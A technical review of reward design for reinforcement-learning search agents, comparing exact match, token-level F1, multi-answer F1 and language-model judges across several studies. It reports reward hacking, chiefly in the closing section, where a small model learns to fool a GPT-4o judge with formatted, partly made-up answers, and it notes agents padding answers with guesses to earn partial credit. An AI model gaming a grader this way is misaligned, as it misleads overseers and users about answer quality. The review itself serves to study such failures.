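| Agent's answer | Token-level F1, one reference | AnsF1, two references | A²Search reward |
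|---|---|---|---|
| Warner Music Group | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Sony Music Entertainment | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Warner Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warner Music Group, Universal Music Group | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Universal Music Group | 0.67 | 0 | 0.10 |

Token-level F1 scores the wrong answer "Universal Music Group" twice as high as the valid answer "Sony Music Entertainment", because the wrong answer shares two words with the reference and the valid one shares only one. It also penalizes an agent that correctly names both owners. When only one answer can match, a second answer is padding, since it helps only if the first is wrong. If the reference list includes both owners, the second is part of a complete response, and AnsF1 rewards the agent for finding it and lowers the reward for adding Universal.

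The reward still encourages guessing on the roughly 81% of training questions with a single reference. If exactly one of two equally likely candidates is right, naming one earns 0.55 on average, while naming both earns 0.87. Naming both is the better strategy unless the agent is more than about 85% sure of one, compared with a threshold of 67% under token-level F1. The incentive to hedge is stronger here mainly because a small α penalizes extra answers only lightly. When Zhang, Niu and colleagues set α to 0.2, the agent soon learned to list many answers. At 0.8, it gave almost exactly one answer per question. They chose 0.4 as a compromise.

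The 7-billion-parameter agent probably still hedged on some questions. It gave more than one answer to 47% of MuSiQue's test questions, although the researchers' procedure found alternative answers for only 19.7%. The figures were 28% and 11.1% on HotpotQA, and 21% and 8.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of the extra answers may be valid ones that the strict procedure missed.

Across four multi-hop test sets, the agent's AnsF1@1 (AnsF1 from a single rollout) averaged 48.4% with exact matching and 62.7% with a language model as judge. SinSearch, an agent trained on the same questions with only the original references, scored 44.4% and 57.5%. These test sets have one reference per question, so naming a valid alternative alongside the reference lowers the score, while a list of guesses can earn partial credit.

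AmbigQA is a better test because human annotators listed the valid answers, 2.1 per question on average. A²Search scored 48.1% on it by exact match and SinSearch 44.6%, although A²Search had not trained on AmbigQA. Guessing several answers can raise scores on this set too, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers pooled the answers from three SinSearch rollouts, a crude way of guessing several answers, the score rose only to 45.1%.

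## Training runs that compare exact match with F1

Three studies have each trained a language model with an exact-match (EM) reward and the same model with a token-level F1 reward, with conflicting results about which produces the better search agent. Song and colleagues found F1 much better when they built R1-Searcher in March 2025. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (February 2026) found EM better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues found F1 better, but by a smaller margin than Song and colleagues did and in a much smaller model.

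| | Song and colleagues | *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* | Jayadas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Algorithm | Reinforce++ | PPO | GRPO |
| Training questions | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, without the easy ones | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| Test sets | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Runs per reward | 1 | 1 at each size | 3 |
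| Average lead of F1 over EM | 20.9 points | −3.1 points (7B), −0.9 (3B) | 3.3 points |

A point is one percentage point, or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first lead is measured in cover exact match (CEM) and the others in exact match (EM).

Much of the disagreement seems to come from training runs that broke down, rather than from one reward producing agents that find better answers. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, the F1-trained agents stopped giving final answers, but in Jayadas and colleagues' experiments, the EM-trained agents failed to finish more often than the F1-trained ones.

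### R1-Searcher's EM run

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three answer rewards, using 8,148 questions, 16 rollouts per question and up to eight searches per rollout. The table shows the percentage of test answers that contained the reference answer (CEM).

| Answer reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| CEM | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
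| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

Nearly all of the 52.6% improvement that the paper reports for F1 over EM comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, where the EM-trained agent scored about half as much as the F1-trained one. On HotpotQA, the EM-trained agent was only 3.4 points behind. The HotpotQA scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 questions, and a gap that small could easily be chance with a sample of that size.

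Song and colleagues suggest that EM may be too strict for open-ended questions. But EM was just as strict on HotpotQA, and the answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA are also mostly short names and dates. The EM-trained agent's score of 29.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA is suspiciously low, given that it had a search engine and had been trained on questions from the same set. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.6 and GPT-4o-mini scored 34.8 on this set from memory.

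The agent's F1 scores give a clue to what went wrong. On HotpotQA, it averaged 55.0 EM and 69.3 F1, so answers that missed the reference still earned about 0.32 each in partial credit. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it averaged 29.0 EM and 30.0 F1, so its misses earned about 0.01 each, compared with about 0.19 for the F1-trained agent on the same questions. Ordinary mistakes, such as a date with the wrong year, often share a word or two with the reference, so misses that share almost nothing look more like blank or unrelated answers. But blanks should have been rare because R1-Searcher's formatting penalty also applies to missing answer tags, so the cause remains unclear.

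The rewards also differed in scale. EM and CEM gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while F1 gave between 0 and 1. Reinforce++ rescales rewards across each batch, which would normally cancel such a difference, but the formatting penalty stayed at 2 in every run. The penalty was therefore twice as large in the F1 run, relative to the gap between a right and a wrong answer. A right answer in a broken format scored −1 under both EM and F1. A wrong answer in a good format also scored −1 under EM, but 0 under F1.

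The scale is unlikely to be the main reason for EM's poor result, because the CEM run used the same +1 and −1 and finished only 1.1 points behind F1. CEM differs from EM only in accepting extra words, and the CEM-trained agent wrote more of them. On HotpotQA, 11.6% of its answers contained the reference answer without matching it exactly, compared with 7.4% for the F1-trained agent and 7.0% for the EM-trained one.

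The experiment used only one run per reward, so it can't show whether EM would fail again on the same two sets. Other changes to the training setup also had large effects. When Song and colleagues trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone instead of both question sets, the average fell from 60.6 to 43.6.

### F1 and answer avoidance

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* follows the Search-R1 setup, with the same training questions, copy of Wikipedia and algorithm (PPO). Its main change before comparing rewards was a shorter prompt, the Fast Thinking template, which doesn't tell the agent to reason before each action. Training lasted 600 steps. The table gives averages over seven test sets for each reward. It also includes a third reward, F1+, which adds two penalties to F1.

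| Answer reward | 7B, EM score | 7B, F1 score | 3B, EM score | 3B, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The EM-trained agents had higher average F1 scores than the F1-trained agents, but their lead was small at 3B and did not hold on every test set. The F1-trained 7B agent was 3.2 points ahead in EM on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the F1-trained 3B agent was 1.2 points ahead on Natural Questions. Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, accounts for more than a third of the 7B gap. Without it, the EM-trained agent's lead shrinks from 3.1 points to 2.3.

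F1 training also produced slightly longer answers. Over the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, the mean answer length was 2.85 under F1 and 2.42 under EM, and the 90th percentile was 4 under F1 and 3 under EM. This is consistent with F1's incentive to pad, but a mean difference of 0.43 is too small for lists of guesses to be common. Some of the extra length may be harmless, such as a full name where the EM-trained agent gave a shorter one.

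Later in training, the F1 agents' scores dropped sharply. At the same time, they gave a final answer in a smaller share of rollouts, while their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed about the same. The paper calls this answer avoidance and attributes it to the reward, which is 0 for both a missing answer and a wrong one, so the policy loses nothing by skipping the hard work of answering.

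Equal scores for missing and wrong answers can't fully explain the avoidance of answering under F1, because EM also gives both 0. F1 should make answering more attractive than EM does, since an answer's F1 is never lower than its EM. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of matching the reference exactly and otherwise earns an average of 0.2 in partial credit under F1. Its expected reward is 0.30 under EM and 0.44 under F1, compared with 0 for no answer under either.

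EM-trained agents do sometimes stop answering. The same paper reports a collapse under EM with Search-R1's longer prompt. In one printed rollout, that agent is asked when the first Curious George book came out. It finds a passage that gives 1941, then repeats "1941" inside its reasoning tags without ever putting it between answer tags. The paper calls this answer avoidance too, but the agent had already settled on an answer, so it looks more like a breakdown in its output than a way to avoid the work of answering. The paper's EM-trained GRPO agents also often collapsed, as did most of the runs in *search r1 does the model actually learn to search*.

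*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for such collapses. Wu and colleagues trained search agents with GRPO, using F1 as the reward and giving 0 for broken formatting. The Qwen2.5-7B agent collapsed at step 58 of 205 and the 3B agent at step 292 of 410. Their outputs first turned into garbled characters and then into repeated words. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training, so the updates mostly made the model less likely to produce the text it had written, including coherent text that ended in a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues think this eventually damages the model's ability to write normal language.

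Their remedy increases the positive advantages on the final answer until they balance the negative ones. It also reduces the penalty for search steps that found useful documents in a failed rollout, and stops training on the tag that opens each piece of reasoning. With these changes, the 7B agent finished training without collapsing, and its average F1 rose from 49.2 to 56.7. Missing and wrong answers both still earned 0, so scoring them equally doesn't always lead to collapse. But this evidence comes from GRPO, and the F1 agents in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* may have failed for a different reason under PPO.

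### The penalties in F1+

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* prevents answer avoidance by charging the agent for leaving out a step:

F1+ = F1 − 0.1 (if the agent never searched) − 0.1 (if it gave no answer)

An agent that searches at least once receives a reward of 1 for a perfect answer, 0 for an answer with no matching words and −0.1 for a missing answer. An agent that answers perfectly without searching receives 0.9. Training with F1+ was stable at both model sizes, and the resulting agents outscored the EM-trained ones by 0.7 points at 7B and 2.4 points at 3B.

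The paper doesn't test EM with the two penalties used in F1+, so its comparison of the two rewards changes both the measure of correctness and the treatment of missing steps. The penalties might have helped EM too. A fair test would train agents on EM and F1, each with and without the penalties.

Another experiment in the paper suggests F1+ has only a small advantage. The paper's final recipe, Search-R1++, combines the short prompt and F1+ with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It scored 0.442 at 7B and 0.331 at 3B. Plain EM with the same prompt and algorithm scored 0.437 and 0.328, so F1+ added 0.5 and 0.3 points. Switching the EM-trained agents from PPO to REINFORCE added more, 1.5 and 3.1 points.

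Not every penalty on the agent's actions makes F1 training more stable. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu et al., 2026) trained agents with PPO on F1 and tried adding a penalty for each search. This sped up learning for the first 40 steps, but the agent then shortened its responses to reduce the penalty, and its performance collapsed after step 100. The penalty in *PiCA* gave the agent a reason to search less, whereas F1+ penalizes the agent only if it never searches.

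### Nine runs with a small model

Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue with five rollouts per question. They compared EM, plain F1, and F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. They ran each reward with three random seeds and tested the agents every ten steps on 51,713 questions from seven datasets. The untrained model averaged 0.092 EM.

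Their computing budget allowed about 180 steps for the first seed, 230 for the second and 310 for the third. To compare runs of equal length, they took the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the first 180 steps of each run. The table shows that checkpoint's average EM.

| Answer reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
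| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| EM | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

EM came last of the three rewards with all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, there would be a 1 in 27 chance (about 4%) of EM coming last every time, and an 11% chance of any one of the three doing so. F1 led EM by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, so one seed accounts for more than two thirds of the total lead.

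*Reason-over-Search M5*, a public data card for the same nine runs, puts both F1 rewards about 7 to 8 points ahead of EM at matched training lengths, more than the paper reports for any seed. The card's table of best checkpoints, which doesn't adjust for the length of the run, also shows smaller gaps. Plain F1 leads EM in that table by 1.2, 2.7 and 3.4 points. F1 with a floor leads by 2.1 and 5.3 points with the first two seeds but trails by 0.9 with seed 44. The paper's average of about 3.3 points for plain F1 is the better estimate.

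Even that estimate depends on when training stops. With seed 44, the EM-trained agent improved from 0.249 in the first 180 steps to 0.318 by step 310. The F1-trained agent also improved, reaching 0.352, but its lead fell from 6.9 points to 3.4. EM may be slower to get started in a model this small. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test questions, which inflates every figure in the table. They consider only the 6.9-point gap clearly larger than this effect.

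On the four multi-hop test sets, 22.8% of the EM-trained agents' rollouts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a floor. But among the rollouts that finished after two searches, the most successful number for all three rewards, the EM-trained agents were right most often, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for plain F1 and 34.1% for F1 with a floor. This comparison may favor the EM-trained agents, since the questions they failed to finish were probably harder than average.

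Most unfinished rollouts during training hit a limit of 8,192 tokens. Before training, 62% to 68% of rollouts hit that limit. By the end of each run, the share had fallen to about 1% with both F1 rewards, but was still between 10% and 36% with EM. In the longest runs, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4 for the F1-trained agent, but only from 6.5 to 6.2 for the EM-trained agent.

Jayadas and colleagues think EM gave the model too little to learn from. At the start, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. At that rate, about 79% of groups of five independent rollouts would tie at 0 under EM. F1 breaks some of those ties, and it often gives some reward to rollouts that finish with a wrong answer. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how often groups tied, but the EM runs had the smallest average updates with every seed, as we would expect if their explanation is right.

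Giving missing and wrong answers the same score therefore seems to have mattered here, but it did more harm under EM. Adding the floor, which puts their scores 0.1 apart when the wrong answer has no matching words, further reduced unfinished rollouts. It had little effect on accuracy, changing average EM by 0.9, 0.9 and −1.0 points across the three seeds.

It is unclear how much of EM's deficit comes from unfinished rollouts. If the agents would have got 30% of those questions right, ten extra points of unfinished rollouts would lower their EM by about 3 points, nearly the whole gap. But with seed 42, the floor raised the share of valid answers by 8.9 points and EM by only 0.9, so most of the recovered answers may have been wrong. At that rate, the loss would be closer to 1 point.

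These runs also offer some evidence that training with F1 leads to longer answers. On average, the share of answers that contained the reference exceeded the share that matched it exactly by 6.5 points for plain F1, 4.6 points for F1 with a floor and 2.9 points for EM. F1-trained agents apparently wrote more correct answers with extra words around them, although some of the difference could come from lists of guesses.

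### Possible reasons for the conflict

Model size alone doesn't explain the results, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better with F1 in one study and with EM in another. Several other differences might:

- **Difficulty of the training questions.** Song and colleagues kept only questions that a 7-billion-parameter model needed at least ten rollouts to get right, which suggests a success rate of about 10% or less. Exact matches were also rare at first for Jayadas and colleagues. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* used the ordinary Natural Questions and HotpotQA training sets, which are easier, so EM had more successes to reward. EM's lead there was also smaller for the weaker 3B model. This could explain why EM did badly in the other two studies, but it doesn't explain why F1 training collapsed.
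- **The training algorithm.** Each study used a different one. PPO has no groups of rollouts to tie at 0, so partial credit may be less useful there than under GRPO.
- **The treatment of missing answers.** R1-Searcher penalized missing answers, whichever answer reward it used. The F1 agents that collapsed had no such penalty. But neither did the plain F1 agents trained by Jayadas and colleagues, which kept answering, so the lack of a penalty isn't enough to cause a collapse. Jayadas and colleagues treat the trigger as an open question.
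- **The choice of checkpoint.** Jayadas and colleagues saved one every 10 steps and reported the best. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* saved one every 100 steps, so it could more easily miss a short-lived peak. With seed 43, the small F1-trained agent's test scores fell sharply between steps 130 and 190, then recovered to their highest level at step 210. A test during the drop would have made F1 look much worse.

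Chance could also explain some of the conflict. In the nine small-model runs, changing only the seed moved the score by up to 3.5 points under plain F1, 3.0 under F1 with a floor and 5.2 under EM. Switching from EM to F1 with the same seed raised the score by 3.3 points on average, so the seed mattered about as much as the reward.

Larger models may vary less, but EM's leads over F1 of 3.1 and 0.9 points in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* are small enough to come from the random seed. That paper's reproduction of the 7B Search-R1 agent scored 0.403, while Jin and colleagues had reported 0.431. This 2.8-point difference between two versions of the same recipe is almost as large as the 7B gap between EM and F1.

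R1-Searcher's 20.9-point gap is much larger than the variation between the small model's best checkpoints. However, a run that breaks down can lose that much, and the seed may affect whether a run breaks down. Song and colleagues would need to repeat the EM run with other seeds to show that the reward caused the run to fail on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

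## Training runs that compare judges with rule-based rewards

Four papers compare a judge with a rule-based check as the training reward, and the judge did better in all four. Wan and colleagues replace token-level F1 with a judge. Jiang and colleagues, who train only the model that searches, compare a judge, exact match (EM) and two checks in between. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) compares EM with a judge for an agent that answers questions about images. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a rule-based check with a judge for a model that reads supplied documents instead of searching.

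In each case, a judge also graded the final test. Models trained on a judge's verdicts, unlike those trained on string comparison, had therefore been optimised for that kind of grading. The table shows how closely related the training and test judges were.

| | Wan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | *MMSearch-R1* | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward | F1 | EM | EM | Simple rule-based check |
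| Training judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o | Probably Llama 3.3 70B |
| Test judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o, same prompt | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Lead of the judge reward | No figure given, under 8.5 points | 9.1 points | 3.8 points | 40.8 points |

The last lead is measured in right answers minus wrong ones, and the others in the share of right answers.

### F1 against a judge on the live web

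Wan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use two tools. One sent queries to Google. The other opened a web page and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite use the page to answer a question, so the agent read a short reply instead of the whole page. The agent had at most ten turns, and a malformed tool call ended the attempt with a reward of 0. They first trained with F1 as the reward and then with Flash-Lite's verdicts, keeping the questions and the algorithm (GRPO) the same, and ran each version three times.

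Gemini 2.5 Flash graded both versions on the same 1,176 test questions, and the judge-trained agents did much better. Wan and colleagues plot this gain as learning curves but don't report its size.

They do report that all their improvements together raised the average score from 61.40 to 71.07. After changing the reward, they replaced GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh rollouts. They then added harder training questions and filtered out faulty, very easy and very hard ones. Finally, at test time, they let the agent continue after an error, which alone raised the score from 69.86 to 71.07.

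That leaves about 8.5 points for the reward, the algorithm and the data. Each change raised the score, so the reward must account for less than 8.5 points, and it may account for much less, because Wan and colleagues describe the change of algorithm as a large improvement too. The data also mattered. Wan and colleagues added the harder training questions because the original ones were much easier than those in GAIA, one of the hardest benchmarks, and in similar benchmarks. The GAIA score rose from 26.2 to 49.2, which accounted for about a fifth of the additional right answers.

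Agents trained with GPT-5-Nano as the judge showed no clear difference in performance from those trained with Flash-Lite. GPT-5-Nano costs half as much for input tokens and the same for output tokens.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding an answer that the judge marked wrong slightly more than no answer, but this had almost no effect. Jin and colleagues had more success with a format reward, probably because their model had no prior instruction training, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already follows a prescribed format well.

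The comparison covers one starting model and 320 training steps. Preliminary runs by Wan and colleagues suggest that longer training would bring further gains, so the F1-trained agents might catch up. In one small-model run by Jayadas and colleagues, the gap between EM and F1 halved with longer training.

### Whether the test favoured the judge-trained agents

Flash-Lite and Flash agreed on 97.62% of answers in the audit described earlier, so the judge-trained agents were rewarded and evaluated on nearly the same measure. This could raise their scores in two ways.

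The agents could learn to write answers in the form the judge accepts. For example, an F1-trained agent that is unsure of a year can score 0.67 by answering "1911, 1912", but Flash should mark that answer wrong. An agent trained on Flash-Lite's verdicts has a reason to choose one year. Its score would rise even if it did not search any better, but users would also get a more useful answer.

The agents could also learn to write wrong answers that both Gemini models accept. The F1-trained agent gets about 39% of the questions wrong. If changing the reward alone added 4 points, Flash would have to accept roughly one in ten of those wrong answers to produce the whole gain.

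Errors on that scale seem unlikely because the answers are short. The agent is prompted to give only its final answer, without explanations or citations, and the test questions ask for things like names, dates and numbers, which leaves little room for persuasive writing. The GPT-5-Nano result is also reassuring, since those agents were never trained on a Gemini model's verdicts.

Wan and colleagues checked 100 random verdicts by Flash by hand, but this is weaker evidence, partly because they don't report how many they disagreed with. If false acceptances explained a 4-point gain, the sample would contain only about four of them. They also describe the check when they introduce the F1-trained agent. If they checked only verdicts on that agent's answers, they could not have detected anything that later agents learned from a judge.

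Regrading the existing answers with EM or F1 would take very little compute. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* did this for its own comparison, and its EM-trained agents scored higher on average than its F1-trained ones, even when graded by F1. If Wan and colleagues' judge-trained agents also scored higher on F1, a fit to Gemini's preferences would be unlikely to explain their lead. A lower F1 score would be harder to interpret. Training with a judge doesn't reward an agent for copying the reference answer's wording, so the agent could find more right answers and still score lower.

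A human regrade would be more informative. The graders could start with the questions that only one of the two agents passed, since these produce the measured gap. If only the judge-trained agent passed 12% of the questions and only the F1-trained agent passed another 8%, the gap would be 4 percentage points and there would be about 235 questions to review. The graders should not know which agent wrote which answer.

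### Exact match against a judge

Jiang and colleagues separate training from testing better. During training, Qwen2.5-14B wrote the answers from the search results and judged them, while Claude 3 Haiku did both at test time. The model being trained only searched for and selected documents, so it could not learn to phrase answers to suit a judge. The table shows the test scores after training with each of four rewards.

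| Training reward | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 59.6 | 77.3 |
| Whole-word containment, then judge | 58.9 | 76.6 |
| Whole-word containment alone | 57.1 | 74.3 |
| EM | 50.5 | 70.3 |

The order is the same on both kinds of question, even though the training data contained no medical questions. But this setup puts EM at an unusual disadvantage, because the model that writes the answers is fixed and can't learn to be brief. A search that finds the right document therefore often gets a reward of 0, and the searcher can do little to change that.

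Containment removes most of that handicap by accepting extra words. It closed 6.6 points of the 9.1-point gap between EM and the judge on general questions, and 4.0 points of the 7.0-point gap on medical ones. The remaining gaps of 2.5 and 3.0 points are probably a better guide to how much a judge would add for an ordinary search agent, which can learn to answer briefly. They are still only a rough guide, because an ordinary agent could also learn to exploit containment by listing several answers.

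*MMSearch-R1* tests an agent that does write its own answers. The agent starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, and it can search the web with either. One question shows a picture of a lunar rover and asks on which day in 2024 its cancellation was announced. The agent has to identify the rover as NASA's VIPER, then search for the date.

The agent averaged 59.5% over five test sets when trained with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 55.7% when trained with exact match (EM). The judge-trained agent scored higher on all five, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. The largest gap was on a set of only 171 questions, where it equals about 11 answers.

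The developers used the same GPT-4o prompt for the training reward and the test, and they didn't check the result with a second judge. This comparison therefore carries a greater risk than Wan and colleagues' that the agent learned to suit one particular judge. The judge-trained agent also used 82.6% of its allowed searches on average, compared with 77.3% for the EM-trained agent, so some of the gain may have come from extra searching. Extra searching can't explain the whole gain, because on LiveVQA, a set of questions about news images, the judge-trained agent searched less and still scored 6.2 points higher.

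### When a strict check teaches a model to abstain

Wei and colleagues report by far the largest gap, because their reward penalizes false negatives unusually heavily. They give +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and measured "truthfulness", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

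The model trained with a judge deciding which answers were right answered 56.6% of test questions correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 24%. Its truthfulness score was 37.2. The model trained with a simple rule-based check scored −3.6 and answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly, which implies that it answered almost none correctly and abstained on about 96%.

The arithmetic of the reward explains how this can happen. Let s be the probability that the check accepts the model's answer. The expected reward for answering is then:

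s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

An accepted answer scores +1, a rejected one −1 and an abstention 0, so answering is better on average only if s, the chance that the check accepts the answer, is above 0.5. If the model is right 60% of the time, answering averages +0.2 with a perfect check. If the check accepts only 70% of right answers and no wrong ones, s falls to 0.42 and answering averages −0.16, so the model does better by abstaining. Under an ordinary reward of 1 or 0, answering would still be better with the same check, because it would average 0.42 and abstaining would score 0.

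CRAG is also hard to score by string comparison. One question asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and the reference answer is a full sentence explaining that she has been nominated twice but never won. A judge accepted the model's answer, "0", but no string check would match it to the reference. A string check can easily recognize an abstention, however, because the model is prompted to write "I don't know".

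GRPO can then make the behaviour hard to reverse. In a group where the check rejects every attempted answer, the abstentions have the highest reward, so training makes them more likely. Once every rollout in a group abstains, all the rewards are 0 and the group gives the policy no learning signal.

Since the documents came with the questions, this experiment doesn't show how a search agent would respond. It does suggest that a developer who wants to penalize wrong answers more than missing ones needs a check with few false negatives. Penalizing wrong answers more can considerably reduce how often the model gives them. When Wei and colleagues used a judge but gave abstentions the same −1 as wrong answers, the model was right slightly more often (60.3%) but wrong twice as often (39.5%).

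They also tested whether their main result depended on the Llama judge by regrading the answers with Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, models from two other companies. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one by 31.9 points under the Llama judge, 33.7 under Qwen and 33.2 under Gemma. If it had mainly learned the Llama judge's preferences, the gap should have shrunk under the other two. They did not regrade the model trained with the rule-based check, but that model almost always abstains, so another judge could hardly change its result.

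### How the test metric changes the ranking

In *DynaSearcher*, Hao, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested several 7-billion-parameter agents on the same four multi-hop question sets and scored them with EM, F1 and cover exact match (CEM). The table gives the averages. DynaSearcher is their own agent, and ReSearch is another agent trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | EM | F1 | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
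| DynaSearcher | 45.5 | 58.7 | 57.2 |
| ReSearch | 44.1 | 54.4 | 48.7 |
| Search-R1 | 42.7 | 53.2 | 46.3 |
| R1-Searcher | 39.3 | 50.0 | 50.5 |

R1-Searcher comes last on EM and F1 but second on CEM, probably because its answers are longer. About 11% of them contain the reference answer without matching it exactly, compared with about 4% for Search-R1, which was trained on EM. CEM gives these answers full credit, F1 gives them partial credit and EM gives them none.

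A judge could determine whether R1-Searcher's extra words are harmless. Hao and colleagues used one only in a separate test, where the agents searched the live web. That test covered Bamboogle, one of the four question sets behind the table, and two other sets. The judge's scores averaged 56.3 for ReSearch and 50.6 for R1-Searcher, the same order as under EM and F1. This suggests that CEM overstates R1-Searcher's performance, although the search engine and two of the three question sets were different.

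DynaSearcher's CEM score also calls for some caution, because CEM was part of its training reward. Hao and colleagues score an answer with CEM if it has fewer than three times as many words as the reference, and with F1 otherwise. With a one-word reference, "1911, 1912" gets full credit if either year is right. DynaSearcher has the largest gap between CEM and EM in the table, 11.7 points, which such a reward would encourage.

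The choice of metric matters even more when some models haven't been trained to answer briefly. DynaSearcher beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.7 points on F1 but trails it by 7.8 on CEM. Gemini used a standard retrieval setup with no training for this task, so its lower F1 probably reflects longer answers more than worse ones.

Jiang and colleagues report a more extreme reversal between a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine and an untrained model of the same size that received retrieved documents. On EM, the trained model scored 27.3 and the untrained model 13.9, so retrieval appeared to hurt performance. When Claude 3 Haiku judged any answer that failed a containment check, the trained model scored 31.4 and the untrained model 48.5. The trained model did better on EM because it had learned to give bare answers, while the untrained model had the right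 information but wrote in sentences.

Changing the judge can also change how models rank, although the example in Wei and colleagues' regrade is small. Their untrained model scored 3.9 points higher than a conventionally fine-tuned one under the Llama judge, but 0.2 points lower under the Gemma judge.

Judged scores from different papers are even less comparable. Wan and colleagues measured a score of 13.8 on HotpotQA for ZeroSearch's 7-billion-parameter agent, while Zhang and colleagues, who built SearchGym, measured 39.1. Both groups used a language model as the judge, but their search tools and question samples also differed.

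These problems help explain why developers often train an agent on F1 and then test it with a judge. Zhang and colleagues do this, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether the agent's answers to open-ended tasks are correct in meaning. Their test follows the procedure of an earlier agent, ASearcher. Their baselines include untrained models, which would lose points for their style on a word-overlap test.

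The number of verdicts needed is another reason. Testing an agent once on their seven standard question sets takes about 6,100 verdicts. Training makes five passes over roughly 41,000 questions, which would require more than 200,000 verdicts even with one rollout per question, and GRPO needs several.

Using different measures for training and testing also makes the test more trustworthy. An agent trained on F1 never receives a judge's verdict, so it cannot learn which wrong answers a judge accepts. Developers who train on a judge can get some of this protection by testing with an unrelated judge, as Jiang and colleagues did, or with human graders.

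## When the judge's score rises but the answers do not improve

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. Jinyan Su documents a clear case in *When the Judge Gets Played*, a blog post from April 2026. A small model's judged accuracy on factual questions rose from about 5% to about 95%, but its answers had not improved.

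### The jump at step 400

Su tested mixtures of rewards for teaching models to abstain on unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics or ordinary questions. Su trained four models with each of four mixtures, using GRPO in all 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o graded each response against the reference answer with the SimpleQA prompt described earlier, and only a grade of "correct" earned a reward.

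Su also tested each run on 150 SimpleQA questions that were not in the training data, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The HotpotQA-only run stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its score on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. The SimpleQA result was suspicious because training on HotpotQA can't teach a model so many unrelated facts.

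The figure for the end of training is much lower, with GPT-4o marking 31.3% of the model's responses correct on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. Su calls this the cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the difference. It can't be due to chance in which questions were sampled, because the standard error at this sample size is only about 4 points. The score may have fallen again before training ended, or the two tests may have generated or graded the responses differently. The diagnosis below uses the lower figure.

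### How Su traced the cause

Su first checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its significant words, and only 6.7% did. The percentages imply that GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150 responses and that only 7 of those 47 contained the reference. Before training, it had accepted 8 responses, 7 of which contained the reference, so the whole increase came from responses without it.

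A containment check also makes mistakes, but longer responses should produce more accidental matches. The responses had become much longer, yet the match rate fell slightly, from 8.0% to 6.7%. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA, where the judge marked 50.7% of responses correct but only 16.0% contained the reference answer.

Su then had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA responses five more times. The scores ranged from 32.0% to 34.0%, and at least 95% of the responses got the same grade every time. The judge made the same errors each time, so random variation between gradings could not explain the high score.

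The responses suggested a cause. They had headings, bullet points, bold text and "Key context" sections with made-up content. On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses had headings and 55% had a "Key context" section. In the other runs, those shares were at most 22% and 13%.

Su tested whether formatting affected the verdicts by having GPT-4o add structure to several models' responses without changing the answers, then grading them again. Su later repeated the test with GPT-5 as the reformatter. The table shows the percentage of SimpleQA responses that the GPT-4o judge accepted.

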